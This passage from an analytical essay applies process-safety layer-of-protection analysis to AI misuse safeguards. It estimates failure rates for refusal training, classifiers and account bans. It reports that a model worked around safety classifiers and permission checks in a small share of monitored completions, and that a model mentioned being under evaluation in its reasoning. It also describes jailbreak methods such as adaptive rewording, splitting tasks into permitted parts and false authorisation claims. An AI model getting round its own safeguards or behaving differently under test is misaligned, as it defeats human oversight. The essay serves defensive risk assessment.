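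Other estimates vary. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index in June and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60, against 51 for those two. The LessWrong analysis *how far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applies to Epoch's index, the lag would be seven or eight months. All of these figures measure general ability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be shorter or longer.

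Suppose that a hosted model gains a dangerous ability on 1 January, and that its layers earn a credit of 100 against persistent individuals. An open-weight model with the same ability appears on 1 May, and everyone whom the hosted model would have stopped uses that one instead. For the world as a whole, the layers have a PFD of 0.01 for four months and 1 for the other eight. The average over the year is

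(4 × 0.01 + 8 × 1) / 12 = 0.67,

a credit of 1.5. Raising the hosted model's credit from 100 to 1,000 leaves this figure at 1.5, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the eight months in which the layers no longer matter. A lag of eight months would give a credit of almost 3.

The assumption that everyone switches is pessimistic, because some people won't know that an open model can do the job or won't manage to run it. The credit also leaves out that defenders can use the four-month delay to fix vulnerable software, which strengthens the outside obstacles. Still, when a developer reports a credit of 100 for its hosted model, that credit covers only one route, and the world's risk could have fallen by much less.

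### Published attempts to put numbers on misuse

No published analysis appears to apply LOPA by name to the misuse of AI models. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) applies it to AI that helps to run industrial plants. It treats the AI and its human operators as the protection and multiplies the PFDs of four layers. It sets the frequency of the initiating event at 100 per cent, so the result is a probability per event, not a yearly accident rate. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) is closer to AI misuse because it deals with attackers. It concludes that once an analysis of a plant includes cyber security failures, the control system and the safety system no longer count as independent, and the usual multiplication fails. Every AI misuse scenario involves an attacker, so it has the same problem from the start.

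Three other efforts estimate the risk of AI misuse with methods from the nuclear industry and similar fields.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer the broadest of them. Probabilistic risk assessment is the family of full quantitative methods that includes fault trees and event trees. Their assessors start from a taxonomy of what an AI system knows, can do and has access to, and trace paths from there to harm in society. The evidence includes benchmarks, red-teaming (paid or invited attacks on the system) and experience with comparable systems. The assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in a coarse band, such as an order of magnitude, and a workbook combines the bands into a report card. As Murray and colleagues quote it in their methodology paper, the suggested likelihood formula is

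P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

Each factor is conditional on the one before, so multiplying them does not require independence. But safeguards have no separate factor. Their effect is included in the second and third probabilities, so a reader can't tell how much credit an assessor has given to a classifier.

Wisakanto and colleagues also doubt that component failure rates suit AI. Engineers can't easily divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid, and its behaviour can change with each new release. This is a serious objection to giving refusal training a fixed PFD. It matters less for the classifiers and account checks around the model, which engineers can at least test separately.

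SaferAI's models are more specific. In the worked example, the team combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios and kept nine for cybercrime. For each one, they used incident reports and case studies to estimate the risk without AI, then asked how the numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, and language models prompted to act as experts supplied estimates at scale. A simulation draws values from the estimated ranges and multiplies the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance of success and the damage. The output is a distribution of annual losses in dollars.

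The AI systems available at the time raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and it fell in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, whose estimates had narrower ranges than the baseline. Narrower ranges lower the average when the baseline has a long tail of large losses. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

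The chance of success in these models is a product of steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, so the steps need not be independent. Where an attacker has alternative routes to the same goal, the calculation treats the routes as independent. Attackers in the models have full access to the AI system's abilities, so the independence of AI safeguards is not considered. In LOPA terms, each of the developer's layers has a credit of 1. The results therefore suit the open-weight route better than the hosted one. If testers fail to draw out an AI system's full ability, the estimates are too low in every scenario, and Murray and colleagues expect this shared error to outweigh any other input.

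Clymer and colleagues are the only ones of the three to measure the safeguards directly. They have experts estimate the yearly number of attempts, the damage from a success and how long people are willing to keep trying. Capability tests show how the chance of success grows with time for someone using the unprotected model. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, then shows how much time the safeguards add. Their central equation is

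p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where r is the number of harmful requests the model has answered, Q is the number a person would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards for those r requests. The two functions p give the chance of success after a given time, with and without safeguards. Someone who needs 60 answers at three a day has them on day 20 from the unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the same person reaches that point on day 60. Suppose that half of all attempters would last 20 days and only one in twenty would last 60. The safeguards then prevent nine successes in ten, a credit of 10, because people give up.

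The method estimates the expected harm per year with the assistant and the difference between that and the harm expected without it. The red team attacks refusal training and the classifiers together, so the method doesn't assume that they fail independently. In LOPA, this combined test would yield one credit for the whole group, against one type of actor. The testers don't lose their accounts, so a separate team estimates how long it takes to get round a ban, and the developer adds that time to the total. Adding the times is itself an assumption, since a person skilled at one task may also be quick at the other.

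Clymer and colleagues assume that different people's attempts are independent. A universal jailbreak, which works on most requests in a harmful domain, breaks this assumption as soon as somebody publishes it. They therefore simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so the three-month figure illustrates the method and is not a forecast.

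The safety case is narrower than LOPA because it counts only the harm that the assistant adds. If an equally capable open-weight model is available, the risk is already high without the assistant. A hosted assistant with weak safeguards might then add almost no risk and pass, even though the total risk from all routes stays above the target.

### How often people try

The initiating frequency is the weakest input to all of these calculations, and nobody publishes a measurement of how often people set out to misuse a model for serious harm. Clymer and colleagues take the number from a survey of experts and spread it evenly over the year. SaferAI's team had more evidence, since cybercrime is common, but attackers don't report their campaigns and victims often don't either. The team's human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of actors and attempts than about the chances of success.

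The available counts don't solve the problem. Murray and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 12,000 incidents of AI use in cyberattacks, but it covers only the incidents that somebody noticed. A developer could count the requests its classifiers block, but that total would mix attackers with curious users, researchers and false alarms, and would leave out harmful requests the classifiers missed.

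For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk. The limit is loose, because 20 years without a type of attack rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 0.15 a year. HSE's threshold for a tank explosion that could kill one person is 15,000 times lower. The limit also covers successful attacks, not attempts, and is based mostly on years in which AI models were of little help.

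An error in the frequency changes the result by the same factor, so if ten times as many people try as estimated, the harm happens ten times as often as calculated. The error doesn't affect the credit, which is a ratio. A developer could therefore defend a credit of 10 for its safeguards without knowing how many people try to get past them, but it would need that number to show that the risk is below a target.

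Even a measured frequency of attempts may change. A tank's gauge sticks equally often whether the trip is good or bad, but people choose whether to attempt misuse. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that more actors would probably try if success became more likely, and that their calculation omits this effect. A count of attempts made while the safeguards were strong could be far too low after someone publishes a jailbreak.

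## Failure rates when the demand comes from an adversary

People who try to misuse a model choose how to approach its safeguards. A layer's PFD doesn't reflect that choice, because engineers designed the measure for equipment that faces pressure, heat and rising liquid. A layer that would earn a credit of 100 in a plant may earn less than 2 against a person who keeps trying.

### Why a valve has a failure rate

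A trip with a PFD of 0.01 is out of action for about 1 per cent of the time, or 88 hours a year. An accidental overfill happens independently of the state of the trip, so it has a one in a hundred chance of falling within those hours. A saboteur who knew the maintenance schedule could overfill the tank while the trip was switched off, so the trip's PFD against that saboteur would be 1.

Valves and switches also fail roughly at random. Their parts corrode and wear out at rates that engineers can measure over many identical units. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, contrasts this with software, whose failures are systematic. Each has a definite cause in the design and goes away only when someone changes the design. Khlaaf argues that measuring software by random failure rates is infeasible and leaves design problems hidden, and that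 the method suits machine-learning models even less.

A safety classifier normally gives the same verdict on the same request. If it misses 1 in 100 test requests, it will normally miss those same requests again. The 0.01 therefore depends on the mix of requests in the test, and an attacker tries to send a different mix. A model's refusals are partly random, since its answers vary from run to run, but they are also weaker against some wordings than others.

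### From one attempt to a campaign

If each attempt gets through a layer with probability p, the layer stops n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

campaign PFD = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| p per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
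| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A layer that misses one request in 100 has a credit of 1.6 against an adversary who makes 100 attempts, and a layer that misses one in 1,000 has a credit of about 10. A developer who wants a credit of 100 against the same adversary needs a layer that misses only one attempt in 10,000.

Some published test results now count attempts in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a model released that September, includes a jailbreak test that allows n attempts and counts a single unsafe answer as defeat. The choice of unit matters a great deal in the card's results for indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an AI agent that reads it. Against an automated attacker, Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of individual queries and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood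 96.23 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once 19 per cent of the time against Astra and 98 per cent against Sol.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the formula overstates the risk when failures bunch together. In another prompt injection test, by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios, was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, Astra's figure would mean a 0.6 per cent chance per attempt and a 45 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If instead 8.5 per cent of the scenarios fell on the first attempt and the rest never did, the chance would still be 8.5 per cent after 100 attempts.

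The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns from each refusal. Suppose p starts at 0.001 and rises by 0.001 after every ten attempts, reaching 0.01 for the last ten of 100. The campaign then has a 42 per cent chance of success, compared with 9.5 per cent if p stayed at 0.001.

Software can also make n very large. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute sending thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system until it gave dangerous instructions it had at first refused to give. With 3,000 independent attempts, even a p of 0.001 gives an attacker a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

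### Bans and fresh accounts

A developer can limit n by banning people whose attempts it detects. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt leads to a ban. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, fails and leads to a ban with probability (1 − p)d, or fails without a ban, in which case the person tries again. Trying again only postpones the outcome, so the chance of success before a ban is

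p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the probability is 0.01 / 0.0595, or 17 per cent, however long the person is willing to continue. The corresponding credit is 6. The probability is far below the 63 per cent for 100 undetected attempts because an account lasts only about 17 attempts on average.

When p is much smaller than d, the result is close to p/d. Better detection then helps as much as better blocking, and a tenfold improvement in either would cut the 17 per cent to 2. The formula already counts the bans, so an analyst who uses it cannot multiply by a separate PFD for them. Blocking and banning may also depend on the same detector. OpenAI selects accounts for review when they cross risk thresholds in its monitoring systems, so a request that the monitoring misses doesn't count against the account.

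A ban ends the campaign only if the person can't come back. With a 17 per cent chance of success per account, two accounts give 31 per cent and five give 60 per cent, which nearly cancels the effect of the bans. More generally, let s be the chance of success with one account and r the chance that a banned person manages to open another. The overall chance of success is then

s / (1 − (1 − s)r),

which for s = 0.17 comes to 29 per cent when r is 0.5 and 67 per cent when r is 0.9. The credit for bans therefore depends largely on identity checks and other access controls. Even these figures assume that the person starts afresh each time, whereas someone on a fifth account has probably learned from the first four.

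So far, this section has counted one harmful answer as success. For biological misuse, OpenAI expects that a person would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow that person down. If someone needs three answers and has to search from scratch for a way to get each one, the chance of getting all three before a ban is 0.17³, about half a per cent. That gives the safeguards a credit of about 200, but only if success with one request doesn't help with the next.

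### Universal jailbreaks as design faults

With a universal jailbreak, success with one request does help with the next. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, compares it to a recipe. In the example above, a person who finds a universal jailbreak before being banned gets all three answers, so the chance of getting all three returns to 17 per cent and the credit drops from about 200 to 6.

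The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave prohibited answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute later found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent.

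These are systematic failures in Khlaaf's sense. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in a system that all its users share, so the PFD is near 1 for everyone who has the jailbreak until the developer patches the system. By contrast, when one relief valve sticks, the same model of valve on the next tank still works, and a mechanic can repair the faulty one.

Against people who learn of universal jailbreaks, the layer's average PFD is at least the number of such jailbreaks a year multiplied by the fraction of a year each stays usable. Four a year, each usable for a week, give 4 × 7/365 = 0.08, which limits the layer's credit to 13 however well it performs in the other 48 weeks. The PFD of a trip is calculated the same way, but people who want to misuse a model may wait for a jailbreak, whereas accidents aren't timed to the trip's failures. If half of the year's campaigns took place during those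 four weeks, the PFD would be at least 0.5.

The developer may also not know that the layer has failed, because a jailbreak can stay usable for months if its finder keeps it private. The UK AI Security Institute points out that developers can't patch jailbreaks on open-weight models.

The comparison with design faults understates the problem in one respect, because fixing a software bug can remove that cause of failure permanently. OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model based on deep learning, so patching one probably leaves an unknown number of others. It says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Estimating a PFD from that difficulty requires knowing how much time and effort the attacker will put in.

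### What a clean test record can prove

If a layer's true PFD is p, it passes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on the PFD is the value of p at which so clean a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To claim a PFD of 0.01, a developer needs about 300 trials without a failure. A claim of 0.001 needs about 3,000. If one trial fails, the 300 becomes about 470.

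For a campaign PFD, each trial must be a whole campaign, with as many attempts and as much time as the actor in the scenario would spend. If a persistent individual would spend 40 hours, 300 trials take 12,000 hours. The testers must not share discoveries, or the trials are no longer independent. Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, and none found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria. If these are treated as four independent campaigns, the result shows only that the PFD is below 53 per cent.

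Even 300 such campaigns would not be a random sample of real ones. OpenAI gave its testers more information than a customer would have. Internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, and the outside organisations could see which stage had blocked a request. This made jailbreaks easier to find, so a failure rate from these tests would overestimate the rate for ordinary users.

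Other features of red-teaming make the measured rate too low. An organised group can keep attacking after a tester's contract would have ended. Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date. OpenAI built one of its jailbreak tests from prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to score worse than Astra. Half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes the result more informative, but it is still weak evidence about attacks designed against Astra itself.

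A random sample also needs a population to draw from, and nobody can list the attacks that people will invent next year. The problem is smaller for casual users, who mostly repeat what others already do. A developer could draw harmful requests at random from its traffic, count how many received an answer, and apply the 3/n bound, if reviewers can identify those requests without using the classifier under test.

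Red-teaming is better at refuting a low PFD than at establishing one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Until the company added mitigations, the PFD against a team with that access was close to 1, whatever the results of the other tests.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. These are the figures that it and its staff have made public:

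| System and type of request | Expert time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Another, released six months later, biological misuse | over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| One model, biological misuse | about 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model, other harmful requests | about 10 minutes | Davies |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026, hacking | about 6 hours | The Star |

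The rows don't form a trend, because they cover different developers and types of request. The Star doesn't specify whether the six-hour jailbreak was universal, though it may be the one for GPT-5.5. The variation still matters for how much credit a safeguard gets, because a developer that measured five hours for biology and claimed the same for all misuse would be wrong by a factor of 30 for the other requests. Davies also says open-weight systems are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

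A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, the UK AI Security Institute found that capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them. An analyst therefore can't carry a credit over from one model to its successor without retesting.

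Converting hours into a PFD requires a model of the search. The simplest model assumes that a person is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour. If the average search takes H hours, the chance of success within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/H), which is the campaign formula in continuous form. An expert who averages seven hours has a 99.7 per cent chance of success within 40 hours, so the layer's PFD is effectively 1 against an organised group that employs such a person.

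The institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert but gives no figure. A persistent individual who is 20 times slower than the expert would have a 25 per cent chance of succeeding within 40 hours, which gives a credit of 4. At 100 times slower, the chance is about 6 per cent and the credit is 18. The seven-hour figure is also uncertain because it comes from a single search. Under the same model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average search time is about 2 to 280 hours.

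The measure also applies only to the first person who finds the jailbreak. The ten-minute result in the table came from an expert who found and applied a publicly known weakness, and anyone else could have done the same. Automation may weaken the measure further, because computing time matters more than expert time when a program does the searching. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI already measures part of its own automated search in computing time, at an estimated 200,000 hours on graphics processors.

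### Adding attacks to the formula

Industrial plants face a similar problem because attackers can reach a control system through its network. *Cyber LOPA* counts a successful attack, as well as physical breakdown, as a way for each system to fail. Its example is a chemical reactor overflow, simulated on a testbed at Qatar University, with a target of one accident in a million years.

Ordinary LOPA gives a required credit of 113 for the reactor's trip, which may therefore fail on up to 0.88 per cent of demands. *Cyber LOPA* assumes that a direct attack on the trip succeeds with probability 0.003. An attacker can also reach the trip through the control system, which adds 0.033 × 0.0426, or about 0.0014. Together these two routes use up about half of the allowed failure probability. The control system and trip can also fail together, because an attacker who already controls the trip can compromise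 the control system with probability 0.28, compared with 0.033 for a direct attack. To compensate, the physical parts of the trip need a credit of 500.

Better hardware can compensate for successful attacks only up to a point. With the example's numbers, if direct attacks on the trip succeeded more than about 0.7 per cent of the time, even a trip that never broke down would miss the target. Similarly, reducing a classifier's error rate on ordinary requests does little to lower its total failure rate once universal jailbreaks account for most of the failures.

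The weak point of *Cyber LOPA* is its attack probabilities, which come from the research team's own penetration tests and a public database of vulnerabilities. The paper presents the case as an illustration, and concedes that researchers dispute how to assign such probabilities and that nobody can accurately estimate how often outsiders will attack. It proposes a probability distribution that changes over time and reflects the plant's prominence and the state of the world. Engineers who don't want to choose a single value can vary it and see how the required credit changes. In the example, raising the chance of a direct attack by 0.001 changes the required credit by about 15 per cent when attacks rarely succeed and by about 80 per cent near the limit.

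### Attackers who react

Varying a number in this way treats it as fixed but unknown. In security risk analysis, Cox objected in 2008 that an adaptive attacker's probabilities are not fixed, because they depend on what the defender does.

To illustrate the objection, suppose two hosted models are equally useful for some harm, each has safeguards with a PFD of 0.1, and attackers use them equally. If one developer improves its PFD to 0.001, the average falls to about 0.05 and the calculated risk halves. But attackers who notice the change will all move to the other model, where the PFD is still 0.1, so the actual risk does not change. Attackers do have such a choice, since the UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break.

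Part of the formula can hold despite the objection. *Cyber LOPA* derives it from averages alone, so the initiating events can come in bursts, as attacks do. But the derivation requires the failure probability to be the same for each event, which isn't true if attackers learn or wait for a jailbreak.

An analyst can deal with that by using the failure probability the attacker will face after adapting, assuming each type of actor takes the best route its time, money and skill allow. In the example of the two models, the PFD is 0.1 both before and after the improvement, and the analyst doesn't have to guess which model attackers prefer. That figure is correct if attackers can switch freely and pessimistic if they can't. Smaller adaptations may not matter, because LOPA works in powers of ten and can tolerate a PFD that is off by a factor of two or three, but not a jailbreak that raises it from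 0.01 to nearly 1.

This rule can hide real progress. If a developer raised the search time from ten minutes to seven hours, the improvement would receive no credit against an organised group, which can easily spend seven hours. It could receive some against a persistent individual, but the amount would depend on how much slower that person is than an expert, and the institute has not published that figure.

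## Refusal training as a protection layer

Unlike the other safeguards, refusal has no equipment of its own. The same model that would write the harmful answer declines to write it. Developers train this behaviour into the model, so every copy has it.

### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text. At that stage it will continue a harmful question as readily as a harmless one. Refusal comes from later training, called post-training.

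Refusal training usually starts with supervised examples. The developer pairs each harmless request with a full answer and each harmful one with a refusal or a limited answer. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. The model generalizes imperfectly to requests outside these examples.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores instead of example answers. The developer writes a policy on what the model may help with. The model answers a large number of requests, a grader scores each answer against the policy, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores have to penalise needless refusals too, or the model would learn to refuse anything that looked sensitive. The early graders were people. In 2022 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described using a model to grade answers against a list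 of written principles, which the company called a constitution. Anthropic still trains towards a document of that name, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in September.

Newer models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to apply the policy in that reasoning. In an early account from December 2024, OpenAI described training a model on examples of reasoning through its safety rules for a given request, then scoring the model's own attempts with a grader that could read the rules. OpenAI credits reasoning with helping GPT-6 Astra follow the company's policies and resist attempts to get around them. The company also uses automated attackers to write jailbreaks and trains the model to withstand them.

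The model receives a harmful request along with the rest of the conversation and any system prompt, the instructions that the developer or a customer places before the conversation. It may reason about what the person wants and which rule applies, but it normally has no copy of the policy to consult, only what training left in its weights. It then answers in full, refuses, or does something in between. In Anthropic's tests on covert influence campaigns, for example, Fable 5.1 helped with the legitimate messages but declined to write the posting schedule that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

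A model trained to refuse produces refusals and answers through the same computation, with no separate device to block anything, so a change in a prompt's wording or context can turn one into the other.

### How often single requests get through

To meet the effectiveness criterion, refusal must detect the harmful request, decide against it and act in time. Anthropic measured this by sending its models harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in production. It ran the test once with no system prompt, through the API that other companies build on, and once with a system prompt, on its website, claude.ai. It also sent sensitive but harmless requests to count needless refusals. The percentages below are the failure rates for each kind of request.

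| Model | Harmful help, API | Harmful help, claude.ai | Needless refusal, API | Needless refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

For a single request, Fable 5.1's refusals would receive a credit of 19 through the API and about 210 on claude.ai. The weights are identical, so the elevenfold difference comes from the system prompt, which also leads the model to refuse about one harmless request in 300. The system prompt therefore belongs inside the layer's boundary, and a company that builds a product on the API without similar instructions can't use the claude.ai figure.

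An average over 16 policy areas is also a poor guide to the failure rate in any one scenario. An analyst with a power-grid scenario, for example, would need the failure rate for requests about attacking power grids. In child safety, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help through the API in only 0.10 per cent of cases, about a fiftieth of its overall rate of 5.33 per cent. Most of its shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic grades these cases strictly, counting some answers that discouraged drug use as failures, so the overall rate probably overstates the harm.

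### Long conversations, rewording and divided tasks

Performance drops in longer conversations. Anthropic has a model play a user who follows a script of aims and tactics over several turns, and the model under test passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 failed 16 per cent of the child-safety conversations through the API and none on claude.ai. The API failure rate compares with 0.10 per cent on the shorter test. The two tests differ in more than length, but the gap is large enough to matter.

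Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. It was slightly worse than its predecessor at resisting harmful requests presented as academic or historical exercises. Without a system prompt, it also scored lower than its predecessor in conversations about biological weapons, surveillance and violent extremism.

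Rewording a request helps an attacker mainly when the rewording responds to what the model has said. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful aims and a panel of five models to judge the results. All three models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts.

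OpenAI tests the same weakness on the model alone, with adaptive attackers and no production safeguards. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* describes the results as better than those of earlier models, but with a worst case still far from 100 per cent. It concludes that a determined person will jailbreak Astra, and that OpenAI's real defence is the monitoring around the model.

Refusal has more trouble with a task divided into parts, since each part may be harmless. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1 with all its safeguards running. In about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, the testers found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit out of Fable 5.1 alone. Requests that stated the objective were blocked. In ten sessions, though, the testers asked only for pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, and four of those sessions ended with a working exploit after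 a less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, so these sessions may have added little danger. They still show a limit that more training can't easily remove, because a model can't refuse an objective it never sees. The results also don't measure the effect of refusal on its own, since the classifiers were running too.

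Refusal training looks weaker in evidence from outside the laboratory. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, examined logs that real attackers had left behind. It found that a bare claim of permission was often enough to get a model's help. When models did refuse, the refusals often achieved little. One person was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and the model began to object only after it had delivered the basic working version. The refusal was correct but came too late to work as a protection layer. Another person was refused and switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

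Talos's logs show that ordinary attackers get past refusals on several vendors' products without sophisticated techniques. We can't get a failure rate from them, because Talos did not count the attempts that refusals stopped. The logs come from people who made mistakes and left traces, and someone who gave up after one refusal would leave little to collect. Anthropic's own audit also suggests that refusals can be bypassed. It found that Fable 5.1's underlying model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

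### The part that refuses is the part that would do the harm

The model's nearest equivalent in a plant is the ordinary control system, and HSE caps the credit for an alarm in that system at 10. Refusal is in a similar position because the model that is supposed to stop the harm also does the ordinary work and would produce the harmful answer.

HSE's rules don't entirely exclude refusal training as a layer, because a misuse scenario starts with a person rather than a failure of the model. But comparing the model to a controller is generous, because HSE requires two functions on one controller to have separate sensors and valves, and the model has nothing like them. The same weights recognise the request, decide what to do and write the response. Refusals, partial answers and extra caution within a long conversation therefore count as one layer, even if a developer lists them separately.

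Some of a model's caution depends on other safeguards. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more when the company has flagged the user as a possible high risk. If the flagging misses someone, the stricter refusals never start, so an analyst can't credit the two as independent layers. A request that misleads the model may also mislead a classifier, and only testing them together can show whether it does.

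The model can also interfere with the layers around it. Anthropic monitored internal use and found that, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. But these cases still violate the assumption in layer analysis that a contained system doesn't act on its containment.

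Jailbreaking can make a model less capable, and so less useful to an attacker, but the loss was small for the strongest model tested in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models and measured the effect on five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 per cent when it reasoned at full effort. If harm fell in proportion to the scores, these losses would be worth credits of 1.5 and 1.08. Scores fell more on tasks that needed long reasoning than on recall tasks, but the strongest jailbreaks barely lowered performance. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on such losses in their safety cases.

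Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals by further training, so refusal training gets no risk reduction credit (a factor of 1) in scenarios where the weights are open or stolen.

### Testing a layer that nobody can inspect

Nobody can yet trace a refusal through a model's weights the way an engineer can trace a trip's wiring from the sensor to the valve, so an auditor has to test behaviour. A developer can measure failures and needless refusals on fixed sets of requests, as Anthropic does, and replay old jailbreaks against each new version, as OpenAI does. Outsiders can check a model against its developer's published policy, which requires only the policy and access to the model. *SpecEval* (2025) did this for 16 models from six developers. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent on OpenAI's policy.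 Those models are now old. The scores also aren't refusal rates, because the policies cover much besides misuse.

However, each result applies to only one model version. On the attacks that it ran against all three Claude models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* recorded success rates of 2.72 per cent for Fable 5, 5.76 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 8.19 per cent for Fable 5.1, the newest. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about three times as often as attacks on Fable 5, the model it replaced. Fable 5.1 also did worse than Fable 5 on Anthropic's single-request test through the API, so the difference is less likely to be a quirk of one test.

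Safety scores for OpenAI's models have also both risen and fallen between versions. *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, lists scores on one of the company's safety tests of 97.1 per cent for GPT-5.2, 99.8 for GPT-5.4 and 96.3 for GPT-5.5. The failure rate fell to 0.2 per cent and then rose to 3.7, about 18 times as high. thezvi suspects that the test was too easy to be realistic when GPT-5.4 scored 99.8, in which case the true swing was smaller. Even so, an analyst who applied the GPT-5.4 result to GPT-5.5 would have claimed a risk reduction factor of 500, when the measured factor was 27.

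A model's name doesn't always identify the version. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while its coding tool, Codex, kept using the July ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes the versions by month. A company that builds on a hosted model needs to know which version's refusals it is relying on, just as a plant that credits a trip as a protection layer knows which trip it has.

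Both companies also revise their test sets between releases and rerun older models on the new ones. This lets readers compare models on one date, but it doesn't provide a record over several years like a trip's maintenance log. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across its system cards.

Models may also respond differently when they detect a test. The LessWrong commentary reports that in simulations built from real tasks, Astra mentioned being under evaluation in its written reasoning 9.6 per cent of the time, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those simulations tested for misbehaviour by the model itself and didn't measure refusals, so the effect on refusal rates is unknown. If a model refused more often under test than in use, its measured PFD would be too low.

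### The credit against each type of actor

The main argument for giving refusal training credit as a protection layer is that many casual users probably give up after a refusal, though no developer appears to have published how many. Refusal training also covers every language, product and customer without extra equipment, and it acts before the model writes any harmful text.

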